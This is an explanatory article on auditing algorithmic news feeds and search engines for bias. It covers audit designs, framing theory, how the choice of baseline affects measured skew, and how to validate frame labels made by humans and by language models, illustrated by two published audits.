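# Auditing algorithmic news and search for bias: what frame measurements show and how far classifiers can be trusted

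## Audits, frames and the measurement of skew

Algorithmic curation is the automatic selection and ordering of the items a user sees, such as search results, stories in a news app or posts in a social feed. Much of the news now reaches people this way. On average across surveys in 48 markets, 54% of people get news through social media and video networks, 51% through news organisations' own websites and apps, and 10% through AI chatbots, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

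An algorithm audit systematically tests a news or search system through its inputs and outputs, usually without access to its code. To check a news system for bias, auditors collect the items it shows, sort them into categories (such as left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, or stories about quarrels and stories about money) and compare each category's share with a baseline. A systematic difference from the baseline is called a skew. Collecting the items is laborious, but the sorting and the choice of baseline can affect the findings as much as the collection does.

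### What the systems select and order

A search engine returns a ranked list in response to a query, but other systems show content without one. Google News is a dedicated aggregator that readers open for the news. Google Discover shows phone users news, videos and older articles chosen to suit their interests and search history, so they may see news without ever having asked for it.

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how that code assembles a timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. Models then predict how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each one, and a weighted sum of those probabilities becomes the post's score. Filters remove posts that are older than 48 hours, already seen or flagged as unsafe,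 and the system adds advertisements last. This process can skew a feed even if no step refers to politics or tone. For example, if angry stories draw more replies and replies raise a post's score, angry stories will rank higher.

Order matters as well as selection. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM. Employees noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one, and American began to list its own flights first. An audit that counted items but ignored their position would have missed much of this, because the rival flights were still listed.

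### Why auditors test outputs

Sandvig and colleagues list reading a system's code as the first of their audit designs, but they mostly argue against relying on it. Harmful code rarely contains an openly discriminating line, and the harm may arise only when the program runs on particular data. Reddit had published part of its ranking formula, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. Some of them ended up testing its output by feeding it data.

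Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code in X's release and found 13 places where running code depends on something X did not publish. The release omits the models that score posts and the real values of the 30 ranking weights, which the published code sets to zero. Readers can therefore see which reactions X predicts but not which ones raise a post's score. An older release, from 2023, was clearer about verification. Its code multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, and verification had become one input to a model whose internal weights outsiders cannot see.

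X can switch on a layer that uses its language model, Grok, to attach 13 annotations to every post in the ranking pipeline, including a political inclination with values such as left, right and neutral. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that uses this label, but they did find code, off by default, that logs how many posts of each inclination the system served to each viewer. Outsiders have neither those counts nor the definition of "left". The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to non-public platform data, possibly including code, but auditors without such access can examine only the outputs.

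### Audit designs

The audit method descends from studies of housing discrimination that US government economists developed in the 1970s. In the job-market version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha. Because the assignment is random, a difference in replies too large for chance must come from the name. Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to online platforms and described five designs: code, noninvasive user, scraping, sock puppet and crowdsourced audits. Beyond these five, news auditors also use randomised comparisons of feeds and offline tests on logged data.

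Fixed queries are the simplest design and correspond to the scraping audit. Programs type the same search terms into an engine, scroll, and save the result pages. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) audited Google and Bing this way before the 2024 US presidential election. It also explains that auditors often run several agents at once because results vary at random, and an auditor using only one might mistake that variation for a pattern. A feed that is identical for everyone can also be audited without simulated users. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) queried Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months. Fixed queries show what a visitor with little or no history gets in response to the researcher's own words. They don't show what real people type or what a personalised account would see. Sandvig and colleagues also warn that causes are hard to infer,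 because the researcher varies nothing at random.

Sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users, let researchers include personalisation in an audit. The researcher gives two accounts the same behaviour except for one feature and looks for differences in what they see. To study advertising, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran three such pairs on TikTok for ten days, each pair a minor and an adult with matching interests, and collected 7,095 videos. The audit of TikTok before the 2024 US election also used automated accounts, and language models to label the videos. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the design is attractive because no real person's activity gets mixed into the result, so researchers can study what the algorithm does before a user has shaped it.

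*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that without a benchmark against real users, nobody can tell whether an effect exists outside the artificial accounts used to measure it. One response is to make those accounts more lifelike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents that act out personas built from survey data, with a language model deciding what each persona does. The model may play a persona badly, but the design compares each persona with itself under two conditions, so the error should cancel if it has the same effect in both. The design helps less with estimating how much of a given kind of content a real person like the persona would see.

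Sock puppet findings also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier TikTok audits. The researchers had to keep changing their code as the platform changed, and their overall findings differed significantly from the originals. The date of such an audit probably matters when interpreting its numbers.

In a noninvasive audit, real users supply the data by reporting what they saw or by donating it through screenshots, saved pages or a browser plug-in. Donation is better because self-reports are unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates of up to 50% in other survey research that checked answers against measured behaviour. Donated data also show what real people see, which simulated users cannot. But a reader who clicks on partisan stories gets more of them, and the data alone can't show how much of the result is due to the reader's choices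 and how much to the ranking. Auditors also need enough of the right people to be willing to share their data. Crowdsourced audits avoid some of these problems by giving paid or volunteer testers set tasks. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of their five designs, partly for legal reasons. By 2014 one of them had received advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a person hired to run the same searches would be unlikely to break it.

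Randomised comparison comes closest to the original résumé studies. Users are randomly assigned to the ranked feed or an alternative, such as a chronological one, and the auditor compares what the groups see. Because users' habits differ between the groups only by chance, a large difference in what they see can be attributed to the feed. The platform can run such a test easily, but outsiders need its help or participants who agree to switch their settings or install software. The results cover only the users who took part and the weeks in which the test ran, while everyone else's feed stayed the same.

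Offline tests don't need a live platform. Researchers train a recommender on part of a log of past clicks and see which stories it would pick for the rest. They know the full pool of candidate stories, which is rare, and can compare algorithms on identical data. But the tests don't directly measure a deployed commercial system, and the log contains no evidence of how readers would have reacted to stories they never saw. The literature on such tests also has a poor record. Bekavac and Mayer cite work showing that flawed evaluation set-ups spread as later papers copied earlier ones. They also cite a reproduction study in which simple methods beat 11 of 12 neural recommenders.

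In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found them concentrated on a few platforms, on English, and on Western countries, especially the US.

### Frames

To measure a skew, an auditor has to put each item in a category. The crudest category belongs to the outlet: the Apple News audit counts outlets by political label, and every story inherits the label of its source. A frame belongs to the text itself. For Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a writer frames an event by selecting certain parts of it and giving them salience, or prominence, which encourages one interpretation over others. He gives frames four functions:

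- they define a problem;
- they diagnose its causes;
- they make moral judgements;
- they suggest remedies.

His example is the "cold war" frame in US foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment and American support for the other side as the solution. One sentence may perform several of these functions, and a frame need not perform all four. Omissions can also matter as much as the content of a frame.

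Take an invented event. A city council closes a bus line, and three papers report it:

- "Mayor and drivers' union clash over end of Route 9"
- "Night nurse faces two-hour walk after Route 9 closes"
- "Closing Route 9 will save city 2 million a year"

All three can be true. In the first, the problem is a dispute; in the second, it is hardship for particular people; and in the third, it is a cost that the closure would remedy. Researchers call these emphasis frames, since each stresses a different consideration. Equivalence frames put the same fact in different words. The best-known example is Kahneman and Tversky's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as one that would "save 200", 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble, but 22% did when the same programme was described as meaning that "400 people will die". De Vreese and Lecheler (2016),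 in *Framing Theory*, consider equivalence too narrow for most political communication and emphasis closer to real journalism. A news auditor will rarely find two stories that differ only in wording.

De Vreese and Lecheler also separate issue-specific frames, which apply to one topic such as biotechnology, from generic frames, which can turn up on any topic. Issue-specific frames capture more detail but make it hard to compare one issue with another. Since a feed mixes many issues, audits of whole feeds tend to need generic ones. The usual set comes from Semetko and Valkenburg (2000), in *Framing European Politics*, who looked for five frames in Dutch newspapers and television news:

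| Frame | What the story does | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of responsibility | assigns the cause or the solution to a government, person or group | .50 |
| Conflict | stresses disagreement between people, groups or institutions | .39 |
| Economic consequences | reports the costs or gains for those affected | .18 |
| Human interest | gives the issue a human face or an emotional angle | .17 |
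| Morality | sets the issue in the context of religion or moral rules | .02 |

Coders answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether it reflects disagreement between parties, and 18 of the questions were used in the final scores. A story's score for each frame is the average of the answers to that frame's questions, from 0 to 1. A story can score high on more than one frame, so a classifier that assigns only one frame to each headline measures something slightly different.

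The newsroom normally does the framing. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*, distinguish selection bias (what to cover) from presentation bias (how to cover it). A feed that never rewrites a headline can still turn presentation bias into selection bias by repeatedly picking the story about the clash over the one about the nurse. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

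### Skew and the choice of baseline

For a category *c*,

skew(*c*) = share of *c* among the items shown − share of *c* in the baseline,

measured in percentage points. When every item falls into exactly one category, the skews add up to zero, because a feed can only show more of one thing by showing less of another.

Suppose a feed shows a user 50 political stories, 30 from left-labelled outlets and 20 from right-labelled ones. Three auditors each compare this 60% left share with a different baseline.

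| Baseline | Left share in the baseline | Skew towards the left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | +10 points |
| Supply: all political stories available that day | 60% | 0 |
| Chronological feed of the accounts the user follows | 70% | −10 points |

One feed leans left, is balanced and leans right, and nobody has made a mistake. The equal split reveals whether the user meets both sides equally often, which says little about the system, since a blind draw from this supply would also come out at about 60% left. Comparison with the supply isolates selection. The chronological feed starts from what the user chose to follow and reveals what ranking adds or takes away. (The sample is small, too. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives 30 or more heads about one time in ten, so the first auditor should collect more stories before announcing anything.)

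The supply is hard to define. On X it might mean every recent post, or only the 1,700 candidates that reach the ranking stage. An algorithm has already picked those candidates, so an auditor who treats them as the supply will miss any skew from that selection. Supply also varies by country, so an identical algorithm returns different results in different countries, as Urman and colleagues point out. A high share of right-leaning content in one country's feeds may therefore come from that country's media.

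Frames add a complication because they vary with topic. In the Dutch data, stories about Europe averaged .60 on the responsibility frame and stories about crime .13. If a supply had four stories about Europe for every one about crime, its average score would be .51. A feed that raised crime to three stories in five would lower the average to .32, even if it selected only by topic. Frames also vary between outlets. The conflict frame averaged .49 in the sober daily *NRC Handelsblad* and .17 in the sensationalist television programme *Hart van Nederland*. An auditor therefore has to compare stories on the same topic, ideally from the same outlets, before attributing a frame skew to a preference for certain frames.

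Skew can be measured, but calling it unfair also requires a norm. American's president told Congress that the airline had built SABRE in order to display its own flights preferentially. He and the regulators agreed that the skew existed but disagreed about whether an airline may do that. The norms for news are less settled. One person may want equal time for the parties, another shares in proportion to votes, and a third the most accurate coverage, even if one side's outlets then lose out. The equal split listed as a baseline in the table above is one such norm. Nakov and colleagues quote a 1973 definition of bias as "imbalance or inequality of coverage rather than as a departure from truth", which was chosen because departure from truth can be measured only where an accurate record exists, such as a trial transcript. Sandvig and colleagues note that algorithm audits have no equivalent of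 an accounting standard.

### Checking the labels

Classifiers, which now include prompted language models, assign most of the labels in large audits. Auditors check a classifier by comparing its labels with a gold standard, a sample that people have labelled by hand. Suppose human coders find the conflict frame in 50 of 200 stories, and a classifier then labels the same 200.

| | Classifier: conflict | Classifier: no conflict | Total |
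|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: conflict | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coders: no conflict | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

This is a confusion matrix. Precision is the fraction of the classifier's conflict labels that are right, 40 of 60, or .67. Recall is the fraction of the true conflict stories that it found, 40 of 50, or .80. A classifier can buy either one at the expense of the other, for instance by calling everything conflict, which gives perfect recall and a precision of .25. The F1 score guards against this by taking the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower value:

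F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = .73.

The same calculation gives an F1 of .90 for the "no conflict" category. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories and gives rare ones as much weight as common ones, is .81.

Overall the classifier agrees with the coders on 170 stories, or 85%. That sounds good until one notices that a program answering "no conflict" every time would score 75%. Kappa corrects for such luck. The coders label 25% of stories as conflict and the classifier 30%, so if the two labelled independently at those rates they would agree on .25 × .30 + .75 × .70 = .60 of the stories. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that they actually gained:

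kappa = (.85 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .63.

The program that always answers "no conflict" gets a kappa of 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare frames. Semetko and Valkenburg report that their coders agreed 92% to 100% of the time on each question, without correcting for chance. Only about 2% of the answers to the morality questions were "yes". Two coders who each said "yes" to a random 2% of stories would agree 96% of the time. The actual coders surely did better than chance, but the uncorrected percentages don't show it.

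A classifier can score well on these measures and still give the wrong share, which is the figure skew is calculated from. The classifier in the matrix has 20 false alarms and 10 misses, so its conflict share is 30%, compared with the coders' 25%. A worse classifier, with 20 of each, would have an F1 of .60 but match the coders' share exactly.

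## Two audits that counted frames: news search engines and RT on Facebook

For *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2026) searched Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News for 57 contentious topics in late September 2024, about six weeks before the US presidential election. The topics came from ProCon.org, a non-partisan debate site, and ranged from abortion and book bans to binge watching. The researchers entered each topic three times: alone, with "Biden on" in front, and with "Trump on" in front. They call these neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning queries, but note that including either name doesn't reveal the searcher's politics. The two names also weren't quite equivalent, since Biden had left the race in July and Trump was still running.

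In this fixed-query audit, a commercial scraping service sent each query to all three engines at the same time, with the location set to the US, and saved up to five pages of results. The collection took ten hours and produced 29,112 results. Google averaged about 70 results per query and DuckDuckGo about 90, but Bing averaged only nine. Most of the analysis uses only the top 20 results per query, because people rarely look further. Judging from the reported tests, the comparison of engines used about 8,200 headlines and the comparison of queries about 5,100, but the paper doesn't explain the drop.

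### Frame shares

GPT-4 assigned each headline one of six frames. Three of them (conflict, economic consequences and human interest) also appear in Semetko and Valkenburg's set. The other three were game/strategy, for headlines about efforts to win support or influence; thematic, for the substance of an issue; and episodic, for a specific event without wider context. The prompt contained a one-sentence definition of each frame, one worked example and an instruction to choose the dominant frame even if several seemed to fit.

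| Frame (% of headlines) | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | Neutral query | "Biden on" | "Trump on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic | 57.3 | 43.6 | 38.8 | 58.2 | 39.4 | 35.7 |
| Conflict | 15.4 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Game/strategy | 15.5 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 10.1 | 20.6 | 23.4 |
| Economic consequences | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Human interest | 3.1 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
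| Episodic | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Google showed far more thematic headlines and fewer conflict headlines than the other two engines. Adding either politician's name roughly doubled the share of game/strategy headlines. The difference between the two names was much smaller, under three points for both conflict and game/strategy headlines.

The table compares engines with each other and queries with each other. Poudel and Weninger had no count of the articles that the engines could have shown, so we can't tell from the table which engine, if any, favours a frame. If 15% of the available stories had a conflict frame, Google's results matched what journalists wrote, but if 30% did, all three engines underrepresented conflict.

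The same gap affects the abstract's claim that ideologically driven queries exacerbate bias and amplify particular narratives. Someone searching for "Trump on alternative energy" in September 2024 was looking for stories about a candidate in the middle of a campaign, and many such stories would be about campaigning. Any engine that returned relevant results would therefore show more game/strategy headlines than it did for "alternative energy" alone. To show amplification, an auditor would have to find that these headlines made up a larger share of the results than of the available stories about Trump and energy.

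The researchers already had the data for a partial baseline. They had collected results well below the top 20 on Google and DuckDuckGo, so they could have compared the frames at the top of each list with those further down. That comparison would hold the query constant, but it would miss anything the engine had left out entirely. It wouldn't work for Bing, whose lists were too short.

### Consistent labels and accurate labels

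These results depend on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. Poudel and Weninger checked the labels in two ways, first by comparing them across headlines that appeared more than once in the data. GPT-4 gave 1,334 of these 1,423 headlines (93.75%) the same labels each time.

That measures consistency (whether the classifier gives the same answer to the same input), not accuracy (whether the answer is right). A program that always answered "thematic" would be perfectly consistent, and it would agree with GPT-4 on 58% of the headlines from neutral queries. High consistency is also easy for a language model to achieve. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports that when a Llama model labeled 1,000 texts twice, the agreement was .99 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Agreement between the models and crowd workers was notably lower.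 The researchers suspect that the crowd workers' labels were noisy, but the .99 doesn't rule out errors by the model, since a model that repeated its own errors would score just as high.

The prompt probably caused some of these repeatable errors. Its worked example assigned the headline "Local Hero Rescues Family from Burning Building" to human interest. But the headline also fits the prompt's definition of the episodic frame, because it reports a specific event without wider context. The invented headline about the night nurse and Route 9 fits it too. A model that follows the example will label such headlines human interest every time, which may partly explain why so few headlines were labeled episodic.

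The second check compared GPT-4 with human coders, who agreed with each other at a kappa of only .23. The authors attribute this low agreement to the subjectivity of the task. On the headlines where the coders agreed, GPT-4 matched their label with a kappa of .69 and a macro-F1 of .74. The authors suggest that GPT-4 may therefore be more consistent and reliable than human annotators.

The two kappas come from different sets of headlines, though. The .23 covers everything the coders labelled, while the .69 leaves out every headline that divided them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters, assuming that the coders used the six frames about as often as GPT-4 did:

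- Two people who labelled at random at those rates would agree on about 28% of headlines. A kappa of .23 then corresponds to raw agreement of .28 + .23 × .72 = .45, so GPT-4's test covered less than half of the sample.
- On those headlines, a kappa of .69 means that GPT-4 matched about 78% of the labels.
- On the other 55%, the coders chose different frames, so GPT-4 could match at most one of them, or half of the labels on average.

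Its agreement with a single coder over all the headlines is therefore at most .45 × .78 + .55 × .50 = .63, or a kappa of about .48. That kappa is still about twice the human figure, so the authors may well be right that GPT-4 was the more consistent coder, but it is a much weaker basis for a table of frame shares than .69.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured this effect directly. Three political scientists and 13 language models followed the same instructions to answer a yes-or-no question about each text from 14 published studies. The researchers compared the models with one human at a time and split the texts by whether the other two humans agreed. In the seven tasks with more reliable human coding, the models matched the remaining human on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they didn't.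 In the tasks with less reliable coding, the figures were 81% and 65%. A test using only texts where the other two agreed would have produced only the higher figures.

Dropping ties has the same effect. One well-known study reported that language models and people agreed about 80% of the time when judging answers. According to *Style Over Substance* (2023), agreement was about 60% when ties and inconsistent votes were included.

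However, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman made a serious case for testing on agreed items in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009). They argued that current theory can't establish a correct label for a disputed item, so the item can't fairly count against an algorithm. They divided items into easy ones, on which everyone agrees, and hard ones, on which annotators in effect choose at random. Under some simplifying assumptions, kappa estimates the share of easy items.

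But annotators who are guessing sometimes agree by chance, and with only two annotators this happens often. In their example, two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, for a kappa of .80. Up to 125 of those agreements could be luck (at 95% confidence), so nearly 14% of a test set built from the agreed items may be noise. With five annotators, 660 unanimous items out of 1,000 make a cleaner test set, even though kappa is lower.

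The model's estimate for the frame audit can't be quite right. If 23% of the headlines were easy and the coders agreed on 45%, the model implies that about half of the agreed labels matched by luck. No classifier could then score much above .50 on the agreed set, but GPT-4 scored .69. The coders probably agreed on hard headlines more often than chance would predict, or their sample, whose size the paper doesn't give, was small.

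Beigman Klebanov and Beigman were defending a way to compare algorithms with each other, but an auditor needs a classifier to measure shares across all headlines. The shares in the table include hard headlines, and GPT-4's labels for those have not been validated.

GPT-4's errors could affect the three engines differently, because the engines favour different outlets and outlets have different headline styles. If the errors affected all three equally, much of the noise would cancel or at least make real differences look smaller. But if GPT-4 tends to label headlines containing "slams" as conflict even when the story is about policy, an engine that shows more outlets that often use the word will appear to favour conflict. GPT-4 may also be more likely to label a headline as strategy when it names a candidate, which would inflate the effect of adding "Trump on" to the query. *Variance-Aware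 LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate if its errors are related to the variables under study. Correcting for such errors requires human labels for headlines from each engine and each type of query, including the disputed headlines.

The audit's validation wasn't poor by the standards of the field, and Poudel and Weninger at least published their low figure of .23. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 27 papers in eight leading journals that together used language models for 50 measurement tasks. Eight of those tasks had no reported validation, and six had a human gold standard but no figure for how well the humans agreed.

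It might also have been fixable. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among their three coders rose from about .27 to .64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too. They take this as evidence that much apparent model error comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions, and that human labels shouldn't automatically be preferred when people and models disagree. If they are right, the .23 is mainly a reason to doubt the one-sentence definitions that GPT-4 and the coders both used.

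### Position in the results

Poudel and Weninger also tested whether some frames appear higher in the results than others, using analysis of variance and a mixed-effects model. Analysis of variance compares average positions between groups and treats every headline as independent. The mixed-effects model is the better choice here because it accounts for which results came from the same query.

The analysis of variance found a very large difference in rank between the engines, with an F statistic of 467, where values near 1 indicate no difference. List length may explain most of this difference. If the test used raw positions, as the description suggests, the average position is 10.5 in a list of 20 and 5 in a list of nine. Lists of 20, 20 and nine would therefore produce an F of several hundred even if all three engines treated every frame identically.

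The query's leaning, by contrast, had no significant effect on rank in either analysis. This is weak evidence against the amplification mentioned in the abstract, because every list runs from first place to last, so the average position hardly depends on the query. The informative test is whether particular frames move up or down when the query changes. That interaction was barely significant (p = .041), and the paper describes it as modest. Evidence for amplification would have to come from the frame shares, which lack a baseline.

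The two analyses seem to conflict on episodic headlines. In the simple tests, Google ranked them higher, while Bing and DuckDuckGo ranked them lower. In the mixed model, episodic headlines ranked lower than conflict headlines, and thematic ones ranked higher. This is partly because the mixed model estimated one effect for all three engines together, and Google had little weight in the average. Episodic headlines made up 1.1% of Google's results, or about 40 in the top 20s, compared with about 150 on DuckDuckGo. But the analyses also disagree about whether the effect of frame on rank differed between engines. The simple tests found that it did, while adding that difference to the mixed model didn't significantly improve its fit. The Google finding rests on about 40 headlines in a category that GPT-4 rarely used and may have applied badly, so it seems safest to ignore it.

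### Outlets

The findings on sources don't depend on GPT-4. Poudel and Weninger compared the outlets each engine favoured using rank turbulence divergence, which measures how much two ranked lists differ and gives most weight to the top places. It runs from 0 for identical lists towards 1. The divergence was .59 between Google and Bing and .58 between Google and DuckDuckGo, but only .31 between Bing and DuckDuckGo. Google gave more prominence to NPR, Pew Research, CNN and the *Guardian*. The largest single difference was MSN, which Bing strongly favoured. Microsoft owns both, so the result resembles the SABRE case, although the audit doesn't show why MSN ranked so high.

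The search engine study measured political leaning using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of whole outlets, scored from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The validity of such ratings is a separate problem. Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning outlets than Google. The paper describes Google's sources as the most neutral in one place and as more left-leaning in another. A lower average score means further left, and whether it is also closer to neutral depends on where the average lies relative to zero.

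Oddly, on all three engines, "Trump on" queries returned more left-leaning outlets than the other queries did. Poudel and Weninger offer two explanations. The engines may be trying to balance the apparent slant of the query, or left-leaning outlets may simply write more about Trump, since partisan media tend to cover their opponents. Counting the available stories about Trump by outlet would show whether the skew comes from the engines or from the supply of stories. Without that count, the second explanation seems more likely to me, but only because it doesn't require a special mechanism inside three different engines.

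The paper lists further limits. The audit ran the searches once, in English, from the US, during a campaign, and put no limit on the age of the articles. It labelled only headlines, which are what most users see before they click. But an article can have a different frame from its headline, and some outlets write headlines to attract clicks. The audit also didn't measure effects on readers. *The Power of Framing* (Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger, 2025), a later experiment, found that even brief exposure to framed headlines changed the direction of people's searches, with a modest carry-over that faded.

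### RT on Facebook

*Blame It on the Algorithm?* (Kuznetsova and Makhortykh, 2023) was a far smaller audit in which people read everything. It examined what Facebook did with posts from RT, formerly Russia Today, the Russian state's international broadcaster, around the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers created 22 accounts by hand, with common American names and no history. Facebook detected 14 of them as fake and closed them during the study. The remaining eight were located in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Georgia (two each) and Texas and Kansas (one each), with locations set through the profile and a virtual private network.

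From 28 October to 4 November 2020, the researchers performed 32 actions with each account, such as searching, following or liking a page, and sharing a post. After each action, they saved the pages Facebook showed. The feeds stayed almost empty until the accounts followed Fox News at action 21, so the findings come from the last 12 actions.

A Facebook search for "US voting" returned mostly established news organisations, with RT near the bottom even for accounts that had engaged heavily with it. The News Feed depended much more on what the account followed and contained mainly RT, the candidates and hyper-partisan pages. Following and unfollowing changed the feed most, and sharing an RT video sharply increased the number of RT posts. Liking a candidate's page had a larger effect than searching for the candidate's name.

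Two coders labelled all 118 RT items that appeared in the feeds, 43 from the page RT America and 75 from RT's main news page. They first separated items about the election from the rest, and then worked out issue-specific frames from the items themselves instead of starting from a fixed list. Three themes stood out:

- **Violence:** unrest and division in American society, in 33% of the RT America posts shown.
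- **Anti-establishment:** elitism and hostility to Trump in the mainstream media, in 29% of the RT America posts and 14% of those from the main page.
- **The candidates:** 17% of the RT America posts were explicitly anti-Biden and 8% anti-Trump.

The last contrast rests on few posts and could easily be due to chance. Out of 43 items, 17% and 8% would be about seven anti-Biden posts and three anti-Trump ones, and ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The base may be even smaller. No count out of 43 rounds to the reported 29%, but all four RT America percentages fit a base of 24, which would mean four anti-Biden posts and two anti-Trump ones.

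Human coding was also difficult. RT uses a lot of humour and sarcasm, and the coders sometimes labelled an item anti-Biden or pro-Trump although it had no explicit political frame. They agreed on 83% to 88% of the issue-specific labels and settled the rest by discussion, attributing their disagreements to how much each coder knew about RT's treatment of US politics. These percentages can't be compared directly with a kappa of .23, because they aren't corrected for chance and the frames and texts were different. A chance-corrected figure appears only in an appendix.

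No RT story reached all eight accounts, and the most widely shown posts included funny car videos and cute animals. On average, an account saw about 20% of what RT America posted that week, although the Kansas account saw 41.6%. Kuznetsova and Makhortykh compared feeds using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of posts both accounts saw by the number that at least one of them saw. Most pairs scored close to 20%, and the highest scored 37%. Kuznetsova and Makhortykh conclude that Facebook selected posts partly at random, so users saw a jumble of RT content without a common narrative.

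The overlap was low but higher than chance would produce. If two accounts each saw a random 20% of RT America's posts, they would share 4% of the total and see 36% between them, for an index of 11%. Something was pushing the same posts to several accounts. The regression suggests that this was popularity, because the number of likes best predicted whether a post appeared. But the direction of that relationship is unclear, since a post that Facebook shows to many people will also collect more likes.

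The evidence that location mattered is weaker. For example, RT America reportedly made up 8.96% of the search results in Texas and 6.52% in Minnesota, but those percentages are consistent with six links out of 67 and three out of 46. Texas also had only one account. A location effect should have made results overlap more between accounts in the same state than between accounts in different states, but they didn't.

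Time is another confounder. The accounts went through their actions in the same order, and none stayed idle as a control, so a change after step 28 could be due to the action or to election day. From around the start of November 2020, Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, meant to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation*. Some apparent effects of the accounts' actions may therefore have been effects of the election. Kuznetsova and Makhortykh call their findings a snapshot that they can't generalise. The feed has changed further since then, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents a later fall in the visibility of news.

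### Comparing the designs

The search audit had enough headlines, thousands of them, to detect differences of a few points, but its labels were doubtful. The RT audit's coders watched the videos and could recognise a joke, but they had too few posts to estimate a share precisely. The RT audit's issue-specific frames could also show whom a post favoured, which the search audit's generic frames couldn't.

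The two audits also differ in personalisation. Poudel and Weninger sent queries without a user history, while Kuznetsova and Makhortykh built one up step by step and saw the feed change in response. However, the accounts Kuznetsova and Makhortykh used had no friends and followed a mixture of pages that few real people would choose.

Neither audit compared the frames shown with the frames available, but the RT audit came close. Kuznetsova and Makhortykh had downloaded every post from the two RT pages for that week, so they knew what fraction reached each account, but they coded frames only for the posts that appeared. If 17% of RT America's full output was also anti-Biden, Facebook left the frame's share unchanged; if 40% was, Facebook cut that share by more than half. This also weakens their account of RT's strategy, because they coded RT's framing only in posts Facebook had selected. Coding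 the remaining posts, from two pages over eight days, would have answered both questions.

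## Whether people and models agree on what frame a text has

In the news search audit, human coders who assigned frames to headlines agreed at a kappa of only .23. Vague instructions could explain such low agreement, as could headlines that support more than one reading. Either problem also affects classifiers, because they are trained or tested on human labels.

### From codebook to corpus

Most computational studies of generic frames use the Policy Frames Codebook or data labelled with it. Boydstun, Card and colleagues wrote the codebook, described in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (2014), because researchers had tended to draw up a new list of frames for each issue. A study of death-penalty coverage, for instance, had tracked an "innocence" frame that is useless for analysing a debate about smoking bans. Boydstun and colleagues brainstormed categories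 that might work for any issue, tried them on newspaper stories, television news, blog posts and tweets, and revised them several times.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Economic | costs, benefits and other financial effects |
| Capacity and resources | whether people, money and systems suffice |
| Morality | religious or ethical implications |
| Fairness and equality | how rights, burdens and resources are distributed |
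| Legality and constitutionality | rights, freedoms and the authority of government |
| Policy prescription and evaluation | proposed policies and whether they work |
| Crime and punishment | law-breaking, enforcement and sentencing |
| Security and defence | threats to a person, group or nation |
| Health and safety | illness, health care and public safety |
| Quality of life | effects on well-being and daily routine |
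| Cultural identity | the customs and values of a social group |
| Public opinion | attitudes, polls and demographics |
| Political | parties, elections, lobbying and manoeuvring |
| External regulation and reputation | relations with other countries |
| Other | anything else |

Researchers can nest issue-specific frames inside these categories, for example by treating "innocence" as a kind of fairness frame. Boydstun and colleagues advise coding tone separately. In their trial coding, coders chose "other" as the main frame for at most 1.5% of stories on any issue. So the list covers the material, but two people might still pick different categories for the same story.

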